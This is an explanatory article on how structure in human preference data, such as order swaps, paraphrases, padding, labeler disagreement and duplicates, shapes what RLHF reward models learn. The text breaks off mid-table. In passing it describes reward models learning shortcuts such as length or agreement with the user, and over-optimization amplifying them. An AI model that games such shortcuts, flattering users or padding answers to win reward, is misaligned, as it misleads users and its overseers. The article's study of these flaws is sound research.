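# How symmetries and invariances in human preference data shape what reward models learn

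## Preference data, reward models and what a symmetry is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number representing how good people would find the response. AI companies use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models for tasks where nobody can write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. The reward model learns from many thousands of human choices. For each one, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This data has a lot of regular structure. Some of it is trivial, such as the fact that the two responses can appear in either order. Some of it reflects the habits of the people choosing, who tend, for instance, to pick the longer response. If that structure determines what a reward model learns, one could predict from a dataset which qualities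 the model will overvalue.

### From choices to scores

Each preference pair in the data consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response the labeler chose. Suppose the prompt is "How long do I boil an egg for a hard yolk?", one response is "About ten minutes, then cool it under cold water", and the other is "About four minutes". A labeler who knows how long to boil eggs will choose the ten-minute answer.

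*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered such data for InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 training prompts yielded far more comparisons than prompts. Other interfaces show only two responses. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Developers usually reduce the answer to a binary label before training, which discards how strongly the labeler preferred the chosen response. The label is also relative, so if both responses give the wrong cooking time, one of them still goes into the data as "chosen".

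The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that goes with the textbook, derives it in a few lines. Every response has a positive strength p, and response A beats response B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as e^r, so that r can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A). The result is

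P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function and r_A − r_B is the reward margin. If the model scores the ten-minute answer 2 and the four-minute answer 1, the margin is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeler chooses the ten-minute answer is 73%. A margin of 0 gives 50%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices likely. For each pair the loss is

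loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

which comes to about 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.31 at a margin of −1, where the model has the pair the wrong way round. The loss has no term for the labeler's reasons. Any property of the text that widens the margin across the labeled pairs will lower it, be that property correctness or sheer length.

The scores then steer a policy, the language model whose responses the reward model grades. In reinforcement learning the policy writes a response, receives its score, and shifts toward responses that score well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the policy maximized the average of

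r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Best-of-N sampling is simpler and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It samples N responses, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose N is 16 and twelve of the responses give the answer as ten minutes. Those twelve are equally correct, so which of them scores highest depends on whatever else the reward model responds to. The danger is that a feature with so little weight that it rarely decides a labeled pair can easily decide among these twelve.

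All of this assumes a scalar reward model, which scores one response at a time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, compares it with the pairwise judge, which takes the prompt and two responses together and returns the response it ranks higher. The judge is often an ordinary chat model instructed to compare answer A with answer B. Comparing every pair of G candidates takes G(G−1)/2 judgments, according to *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation. Sixteen responses therefore need 120 judgments, or 240 if the judge compares each pair in both orders, while a scalar model needs sixteen scores.

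Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that one can train the policy directly on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, without a separate reward model. The policy then has an implicit reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is higher the more training has raised the response's probability relative to the starting model.

### Five changes to one preference pair

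Here, a symmetry is a change to the data whose effect on the correct label we know in advance. A model has the matching invariance if its scores, or at least its rankings, stay the same under that change. Scores can change without changing the ranking. For example, a rewording that adds half a point to both answers to a question leaves their ranking the same, but it would give the reworded answers an advantage over the originals in best-of-N selection.

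| Change | In the egg example | What an ideal reward model does |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | The ten-minute answer comes second instead of first | Prefers the same answer by the same margin |
| Paraphrase both | "Boil it for roughly ten minutes, then run cold water over it"; "Roughly four minutes" | Keeps both scores, and so the margin |
| Pad one with empty words | The four-minute answer now opens with "Great question! Many people wonder about this." | Gives the padded answer no credit for the extra words |
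| Change the labeler | A different contractor judges the same pair | Keeps both scores, since the question has a right answer |
| Add a near-duplicate | A third response reads "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" | Scores it almost exactly like the original and leaves the old margin alone |

The order swap is the cleanest of the five because it doesn't depend on what the responses are about or on how people judge them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in reward models, states formally that the label for A against B equals one minus the label for B against A, so every pair is equivalent to its flipped copy with the label inverted.

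Padding is a less clear case of a symmetry. Many readers dislike filler, so a reward model could reasonably score the padded answer slightly lower. We know in advance only that padding should not raise the score.

Changing the labeler is even less certain to preserve the correct label. It does so when the question has a right answer. But if both responses had said ten minutes, one curtly and the other chattily, two careful labelers could permanently disagree about which was better, and no single pair of scores would be right for both.

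This last change is easy to confuse with the order swap, because "labeler-order invariance" can refer to either. The term can mean that the order in which a labeler sees the two responses does not affect the label. Position bias, a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears on the screen, breaks this invariance. The term can also mean labeler exchangeability, the assumption that labels can be pooled without regard to who gave them. Randomizing the display order can turn position bias into noise, but it does not make labelers interchangeable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no annotator effects, among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and notes that real data often violates the model's assumptions.

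Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, interpret the pooled figure as variation across labelers who are each perfectly consistent. Each labeler adds a private bias to the true value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across labelers, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. The 73% for the ten-minute answer is then the share of labelers who would choose it. But the formula fits equally well if all labelers are identical and each would choose that answer 73% of the time. With one label per pair, we cannot distinguish these two populations from the data, which is one of several limits on what comparisons can identify.

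For a single well-managed team, exchangeability may be a fair approximation. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about the public at large.

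### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

The paraphrase and padding rows rest on a distinction between core and spurious features. A core feature is a property of a response that the true preference depends on, such as whether the cooking time is right. A spurious feature correlates with being chosen in the data but does not make a response better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) assume that human preferences are invariant to spurious features, meaning that preferences do not change if someone alters these features and holds the core features (which they call "causal") fixed. They also acknowledge that annotators may favor longer or more formal responses of equal content.

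Those two statements are consistent only if "human preferences" means something other than what labelers click, such as what people would want on reflection or what the developer wants the policy to do. Calling length spurious is therefore a decision about the goal, which data can't settle. For someone who needs an answer while cooking, for example, brevity may well be a core feature.

A shortcut is a spurious feature that the reward model uses to predict labels. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) treat operations such as lengthening a response or changing its tone as a mathematical group of transformations. Their ideal is a symmetry, in which the reward stays constant under all of these transformations. This description is helpful but idealized, because every operation in a group has an exact inverse and edits to prose meet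 that condition only loosely.

### Built in, present in the labels, or only wanted

People use the phrase "symmetries of preference data" for three quite different situations, and it matters a great deal which one applies.

Some invariances come from the form of the model. A scalar reward model scores each response separately and takes the difference, so swapping two responses can change the margin from 1 to −1 and the predicted probability that the first is preferred from 73% to 27%. Sun and colleagues call this property antisymmetry, and it holds whatever the training data. The data also can't determine the overall level of the scores, because a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt cancels in the difference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone.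 Pairwise judges are not guaranteed to be antisymmetric. *Think Before You Score* reports that judges, especially smaller models, often changed their verdict when the order of the responses changed.

Building an invariance into a reward model does not make the preference data invariant, so the model can still learn biases from the data. Suppose labelers tend to prefer the response on the left, and a company always puts its newer model's response there. A scalar reward model does not receive a response's position as input, but it is trained on many pairs in which the newer model's style won, and training will push it to score that style highly. A scalar model also has no input for the labeler, so it gives a response the same score whoever the labeler was. This does not make labelers exchangeable, because their preferences can still differ, and the model has to fit them all with one score.

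Regularities in the labels are different from symmetries. Chosen responses tend to be longer, for example, but this is a statistical fact about a dataset and may not hold in the next one. Ye and colleagues illustrate the risk with agreement. If most chosen responses in the training data agree with the user, a reward model can learn to score agreement, and it will then misrank a test pair whose better response disagrees. This regularity works against an invariance, since the score ideally shouldn't depend on whether the response flatters the user.

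Some invariances that developers want are missing from the preference data. An ordinary dataset rarely pairs a response with its paraphrase and labels the two as equal, so nothing in the loss pushes their scores to be equal. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, measures accuracy and consistency across paraphrases separately. A strong scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the right response in 70% of pairs but kept its ranking consistent across paraphrases only 58% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model that ranked the whole list of candidates at once, had a similar accuracy of 68% but was consistent only 10% of the time. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model has the invariance.

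Adding ties to the preference data can teach a reward model to ignore spurious features. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a chosen response and apply a known transformation that changes its spurious features but roughly preserves its core features. They then add the two versions to the data as a tie, with each version labelled the winner equally often. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered examples whose labels follow from a symmetry. The method depends on the quality of the transformation, because an edit that also damages the content would teach the model to ignore a real difference.

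### The claim under test

The claim is that a regularity in the preference data becomes a feature that the reward model scores. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert treats this as more or less established, with biases passing from the data into the model and over-optimization then amplifying them into behavior. But a regularity may be too weak for the reward model to pick up, and the model may also score features that it did not learn from the preference data.

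Evidence for the regularity comes from counts of how often labelers prefer the longer or the first-shown response, and from experiments in which labelers judge the same pair in both orders. Evidence about how the data affect the reward model comes from mathematical results on which weights minimize the loss, and from experiments in which researchers add a regularity to the training data or remove one, train a new model, and examine the scores it gives.

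Tests on finished reward models also provide evidence about this effect, but less directly. A typical test uses a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ as nearly as possible in one feature. If the padded egg answer outscores the plain one, the model rewards padding, but the test can't show whether it learned this from the preference data or inherited it from the language model it was built on.

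## Theory: what comparison labels can and cannot identify

Even with unlimited preference pairs from labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a reward model could learn the wrong scores, because different reward functions can predict the same choices. Statisticians call a reward partially identifiable when the data only narrow it down to a set of candidates. More data of the same kind will not shrink that set.

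*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns data, and groups together all rewards that produce the same data. The ambiguity within a group is harmless if every reward in it leads to the same result in use, such as the same policy. For any change to a reward, we therefore need to know whether the labels would reveal it and whether it would change the policy.

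### Adding a function of the prompt

A constant added to the score of every response to a prompt cancels in the margin, and it can be a different constant for each prompt. Call it b(x), a function of the prompt alone, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x). For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + b(x) − r(x, B) − b(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Every Bradley–Terry probability therefore stays the same, and so does the training loss. The labels leave one number per prompt completely open.

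The labels determine the margin. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) derives it by inverting the logistic function, so if a share P of labelers would choose A, the margin is log(P / (1 − P)).

A single score therefore means little. If a developer filters training data by keeping every response that scores above 3, whether an answer about eggs is kept depends on b(x), which the labels give no information about. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the usual remedy is to impose a normalization or to read the scores only as comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. A neural network will still produce scores that look comparable across prompts because it uses the same weights for all of them.

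Labelers could supply the missing information by comparing responses to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues point out that the theory allows this. A comparison between an answer about eggs and an answer about tax would carry information about the difference between the two values of b. With enough such comparisons, only one constant would remain undetermined for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues instead propose these comparisons to reduce labeling mistakes, since responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality.

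For training a policy on one prompt at a time, the open shift is harmless, as Rafailov and colleagues proved. The policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator by exp(b(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, and the two cancel.

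### Changing the scale

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant other than 1 keeps the ranking of answers the same but changes the optimal policy. Suppose the starting model gives the ten-minute and four-minute answers equal probability, their rewards are 2 and 1, and β is 1. The optimal policy then gives the ten-minute answer 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards raises that to 88%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. A developer who tunes β can therefore undo a uniform change of scale without noticing it.

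Changing β cannot undo an uneven stretch of the rewards. Consider three answers to which the starting model assigns equal probability: a clear correct one, a padded correct one and a wrong one. Suppose one reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them 2, 1.9 and 0. Both rank all three pairs correctly, so both would score perfectly on an accuracy benchmark. But with β at 1, the policy trained on the first model writes the padded answer 24% of the time, while the policy trained on the second writes it 44% of the time.

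Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to be right up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that keeps the order of the scores. This is true for best-of-N sampling, which depends only on which response scores highest, but not for the KL-penalized training described above.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labels identify the scale of the reward because labelers make mistakes. An 88% preference for one answer implies a larger difference in reward than a 73% preference, whereas labelers who always chose the better answer would show only which one was better. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with this kind of noise leave less ambiguity about the reward than perfect comparisons, which leave at least its scale undetermined. They acknowledge that their theorems assume infinite data and noise of exactly this form, neither of which holds in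 practice.

The assumption about noise affects the scale of the learned rewards. Suppose that for a true difference of Δ, hurried labelers choose the better response with probability σ(Δ) and careful ones with probability σ(2Δ). A Bradley–Terry fit will return rewards twice as large for the careful labelers, even though the responses are no better, and a policy trained on those rewards with the same β will move further from its starting point.

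If a reward model ranks every pair in a finite training set correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss further. The loss per pair drops from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. The final scale of the scores then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights.

### Swapping the order

Antisymmetry requires the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A to add up to 1. A scalar reward model meets this condition by construction, but a pairwise judge has to learn it.

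*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to how language models process the long text containing both responses. The models encode each word's position and process each word using only the words before it, so they never handle the two responses in the same way.

The common remedy is to shuffle the order during training, or to train on each pair in both orders with the label flipped. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, point out that this encourages antisymmetry but does not guarantee it on every input. The model ends up roughly antisymmetric on the training pairs but may not be on new ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the output of models trained with shuffling as still highly asymmetric.

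Averaging the judge's two outputs does guarantee it. Write p(A, B) for the judge's probability that A is better when A comes first, and p(B, A) for its probability that B is better when B comes first. The averaged probability that A beats B is

½ · [p(A, B) + 1 − p(B, A)].

The value of this formula and its value with A and B swapped always add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives the ten-minute answer a probability of 80% when it comes first, and the four-minute answer 40% when that one comes first. These add up to 120%. Averaging each answer's probability over the two orders gives 70% and 30%, which shows that the judge was adding ten points to whichever response it read first.

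The guarantee requires reading every pair in both orders, and it covers only consistency. A judge that always picks the first response would average exactly 50% on every pair, which is antisymmetric but useless for telling which response is better.

Sun and colleagues ask whether a reward model needs built-in antisymmetry. They propose a looser target, order consistency, which is the probability that the model's ranking of a pair agrees with the label. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is one way to pursue it. Their alternative trains an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single prompt and response, whether that response won its comparison. The classifier may predict that both responses in a pair won, but its log-odds still give each response a single score, so swapping the order of the responses doesn't change their ranking.

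They also prove that a model which nearly always agrees with the labels will nearly always agree with the true order. Even in the most lenient case, the proof requires labelers to pick the truly better response more than 90% of the time on all but a small share of pairs. Two independent labelers who were each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs, but OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed on only 72.6%. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about ordinary preference data.

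### Preferences that run in a circle

Antisymmetry concerns one pair at a time. A scalar reward also forces the pairs to fit together, since the margins around any loop must cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle in which labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because all three score differences would have to be positive, but they sum to zero. If 73% of labels favor the preferred response in each pair, the model's best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

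Labelers can produce such cycles without being confused. Chau and colleagues suggest that different features may matter in different comparisons. For example, a labeler might go by accuracy when two answers clearly differ in it and by friendliness otherwise. Answer A is the friendliest and least accurate, C is the most accurate and least friendly, and B is between them on both. A and B differ little in accuracy, as do B and C, so the labeler chooses the friendlier answer each time, A over B and B over C. A and C differ clearly in accuracy, so the labeler chooses C over A.

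Zhang and colleagues built a model that can represent a preference cycle and remains antisymmetric. It gives each response a vector instead of a single number, and computes the log-odds for a pair by rotating one vector a quarter turn and taking its inner product with the other. For unit vectors in a plane, this is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240°, each of the three comparisons in the cycle has log-odds of sin 120°, or about 0.87, which is a probability of about 70%. Reversing any comparison flips the sign of its log-odds. If one coordinate is the same for every response, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

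This model was almost perfectly accurate on a dataset of cyclic preferences that they assembled for the purpose, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The result confirms the algebra but does not show how common cycles are among labelers comparing chatbot responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that cycles appear in human judgments. Chau and colleagues found that dropping the assumption of a single ranking improved predictions on every real-world dataset they tried. This suggests that the assumption often fails at least partly, but not that it fails badly for AI responses.

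### Four pairs that two rewards explain equally well

Shortcuts arise from a different gap in the data, the lack of any comparisons between some kinds of response. None of the results above involves shortcuts. The prompt shift, for example, cannot make a reward model favor long answers over short ones to the same question.

One reward function, the correctness reward, gives 2 points to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Another, the length reward, gives one point for every ten words, regardless of content. A company has labels for the first four pairs below, and the labeler chose the correct answer in each.

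| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Margin for the correct answer, correctness reward | Margin for the correct answer, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long to boil an egg | 30 words | 10 words | +2 | +2 |
| The capital of Australia | 25 words | 5 words | +2 | +2 |
| How many legs a spider has | 40 words | 20 words | +2 | +2 |
| The planet nearest the Sun | 35 words | 15 words | +2 | +2 |
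| The freezing point of water (not in the data) | 10 words | 30 words | +2 | −2 |

Both rewards predict each of the four labels with 88% probability, so their losses are identical. On the fifth pair, the correctness reward gives the correct answer an 88% chance of winning, and the length reward gives it 12%. A million more pairs like the first four would not help choose between them. Any weighted average of the two rewards fits just as well, and an equal mixture gives the fifth pair a margin of zero.

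Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, prove the general statement. They split what might drive a label into a contextual signal S, which measures how well the responses serve the prompt, and an artifact A, such as length or bold type, which depends on the responses alone. Leaving out a noise term, the chance that the first response wins is σ(β_s·S + β_a·A + α), where the two weights β_s and β_a say how much each part counts. Now suppose that A and S are perfectly correlated, so that A = kS + c. If the artifact has no influence at all, β_a is 0, but the same probability can also be written as

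σ((β_s − k)·S + A + (α − c)),

in which the artifact has a weight of 1. Both formulas give the same probability for every pair in the data. In the table, S is the difference in correctness, A is the difference in length in tens of words, and k is 2.

Their proposition is only that the two explanations are "not always distinguishable", and the proof relies on this extreme case. Real correlations are weaker. If the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' example, a model that only counts words will be 80% accurate, but the 20% of pairs it gets wrong are evidence against it. The extreme case lacks a condition that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call latent positivity, which requires every combination of the underlying features to have some chance of occurring. Their example of two features that rarely occur together is completeness and brevity. When a combination is rare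 but not absent, the data can in principle separate the two features, but a reliable estimate takes many more pairs.

Collecting the missing combinations shows what drives the label, which may not be what makes a response better. If the labelers prefer long answers, a dataset with many short correct answers and long wrong ones will accurately reflect that preference, and the reward model will learn to score length because length did influence the choices. Perfect confounding and biased labelers can produce the same shortcut, but new pairs from the same labelers fix only the confounding. Liu and colleagues instead create extra pairs and label them by rule, for example by setting a response against one written for a different prompt.

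### What picks among the rewards that fit

We can use symmetries and gaps in the data to work out which differences between rewards the labels leave undetermined, but not to predict which of the remaining rewards a given training run will produce. In the example above, the algebra gives no reason to expect the length reward over the correctness reward, so which one the model learns depends on something other than the labels.

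One candidate is a preference for small weights. If the reward is u times correctness (1 or 0) plus v times length in tens of words, the weights with the smallest u² + v² that give all four pairs a margin of 2 are u = 0.4 and v = 0.8. Under this reward, the long wrong answer in the fifth pair has a 77% probability of being preferred. If length is measured in hundreds of words instead, the same rule applied to the same labels and texts gives u = 1.92 and v = 0.38, and the short correct answer has an 86% probability of being preferred. A feature that varies more in the model's internal representation needs a smaller weight to produce the same difference in reward, so a preference for small weights makes the reward depend more on that feature.

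Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that gradient descent follows essentially this rule when a reward model adds one trainable layer of weights on top of a fixed language model and the training responses are single words. In practice, training usually changes the language model as well, so the theorem indicates only a tendency.

The same paper shows how much the form of the reward can matter. Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the same data, with the same loss and from the same language models. The explicit kind computes its score from the model's internal representation of the whole response. The implicit kind, used in DPO, relies on the probability the model assigns to the response's words. The chosen responses expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones disagreement, with only four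 wordings of each. Both kinds ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

A score of 2% is far worse than guessing. According to the paper's analysis of the training updates, this can happen because raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning if the two share few words. The experiment is deliberately extreme, with eight responses in all. With ordinary chat data, the implicit models were also less robust than the explicit ones to paraphrase and translation, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

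What a reward model learns also depends on the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama with identical preference data and settings. The models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models differed in the same direction before any preference training.

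The gap narrowed as the number of preference pairs grew, and it had largely disappeared with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. This is expected if pretraining fills in whatever the labels leave open. But the gap remained after 100,000 pairs for reward models built on a third family, Qwen, and it was still large in a pair of published Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those two were trained with an extra penalty that preserves the language model's ability to write text. The penalty may also have preserved the language model's leanings, though Christian and colleagues did not test this. Predicting a reward model's scores on comparisons that the preference data seldom cover therefore requires knowing which language model it started from and how its developers trained it.

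## Theory: pooled labelers and near-duplicate responses

When pooled labelers disagree for lasting reasons, a scalar reward model can only learn a compromise between their preferences. That compromise also depends on the mix of responses in the dataset, including how many near-copies of each response there are.

### What pooling assumes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose developer asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users come from high-income families and find the information a slight nuisance. Then 80% of the labels are against including it and 20% are in favor. The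 labels don't show how badly the other 20% of users need the information, because each label counts once however much the labeler cares.

Pooling can go wrong in two ways. If some labelers judge mostly one kind of pair, the pooled percentages misstate what the whole group thinks. A developer can prevent this by assigning labelers to pairs at random. Pooling can also go wrong if people don't share a single reward function, as the chatbot's users clearly don't, and random assignment can't fix that.

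Some disagreement among labelers is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit ranks responses by their mean reward across labelers if the labelers' deviations from that mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical condition holds. In the Pell Grant example, the distribution differs between responses because the users disagree far more about the grant than about the rest of the advice.

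### The fit ranks responses by average win rate

A response's average win rate is how often a random labeler would choose it over another response drawn at random from the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels and a separate adjustable score for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, produces the same ranking.

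Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference to first order. For the score of response y, this condition works out as

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y chosen over z),

where z runs over the responses in the dataset. The right-hand side is y's average win rate. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts, and it rises with r(y) in the same way for every response. A response with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

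Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, sharpen the result for a fit with a penalty on large scores. For every response x,

observed average win rate of x = λ · r(x) + predicted average win rate of x,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. There is one equation per response, and together they have a single solution. The average win rates thus determine the rewards themselves and not only their order. Two populations that disagree on every individual pair will get identical rewards if their averages match.

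The rule can favor responses that few people like best. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025), a third of labelers value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The mean reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries but only 1 for medium ones. Yet the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest fitted reward. The lead is tiny, but it is enough for best-of-N selection to pick the medium summary. Tests of this reward model would show that it favors medium length, although two thirds of the labelers rank medium second.

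Shirali and colleagues show that the implicit reward in DPO follows the same ranking. The result is less exact for real reward models, which cannot adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response below one that every labeler considers worse. This can happen because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons, and it cannot happen when each score is adjusted separately.

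Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
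|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model is a compromise on both measures. This fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it, since most ways of averaging two sets of labels would give an intermediate result. A small synthetic experiment in the same paper is a stronger test. For some items, a hidden variable made the true value either high or zero, with equal probability. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the mean.

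### Labels without names cannot reveal the mean reward

A developer might prefer the mean reward across labelers to the average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover the mean reward for every population, even with unlimited labels, only two types of labeler and only two responses. Their proof constructs two populations that produce the same labels, as in the following numerical example.

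In one population, everyone's reward for B is 0.69 higher than for A, so each labeler chooses A a third of the time. In another, half the labelers value B 6.9 more than A, and the other half value B 0.69 less than A. The first half almost never choose A and the second half choose it two thirds of the time, so A again gets about a third of the labels. But B's mean advantage is 0.69 in the first population and 3.1 in the second. Increasing the first half's reward for B even further would barely change the labels, but it would raise the mean without limit. Any algorithm that learns only from these labels has to return the same answer for both populations, so its estimate of the mean can be wrong by any amount.

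In this example B is ahead in both populations, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even the order of the mean rewards can be impossible to recover from the labels. Suppose all labelers always choose the response they prefer, and 60% prefer A by one point. If the other 40% prefer B by one point, A has the higher mean. If they prefer B by ten points, B has the higher mean, but the labels still split 60 to 40.

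How much this matters depends on whether the mean of the labelers' rewards is the right target. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural target, because only weighted averages of those rewards give a well-defined objective and unequal weights would need a special justification. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious, because the mean would help the low-income students but also give great influence to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

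Recording who gave each label helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per labeler can be enough to identify the mix of labeler types, under some conditions on how rewards depend on features. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct DPO approximately.

Labeler identity can also be used to estimate how reliable each labeler is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates this jointly with the rewards. It builds on an older method, Crowd-BT, which in effect assumes that each label follows either the true reward or its exact reverse. That assumption is sensible for catching careless workers, but with the admissions chatbot it could misclassify a student who wants to hear about grants as an unreliable labeler.

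Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose a reward model that doesn't require labelers' identities and returns a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution means that labelers probably disagree. In one version of the model, scoring each response by the low end of its distribution reduced the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The method detects disagreement but doesn't show who disagrees or how the disagreement should be settled.

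### A duplicate can reverse a ranking

A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses in which raising the third's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the fitted ranking of the other two. This happens even with unlimited data, so collecting more labels from the same mix of responses would not correct it.

They found a similar effect using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated a reward for each of the four answers among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third answer had the highest average win rate, although none of the three groups ranked it first. "Not at all likely" had the highest mean reward. A moderate change in how often each answer served as an opponent also changed which answer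 had the highest win rate. The opinions are real, but the pairwise comparisons are calculated from a model of the survey answers, so this is only indirect evidence about labelers who compare chatbot responses.

The clearest case of a near-duplicate is an exact copy. Suppose labelers choose A over B 60% of the time and B over D 65% of the time, and are evenly split between A and D. A developer then adds a second copy of D.

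| Response | Against A | Against B | Against D | Average with one D | Average with two Ds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 50% | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| B | 40% | – | 65% | 0.525 | 0.567 |
| D | 50% | 35% | – | 0.425 | 0.450 |

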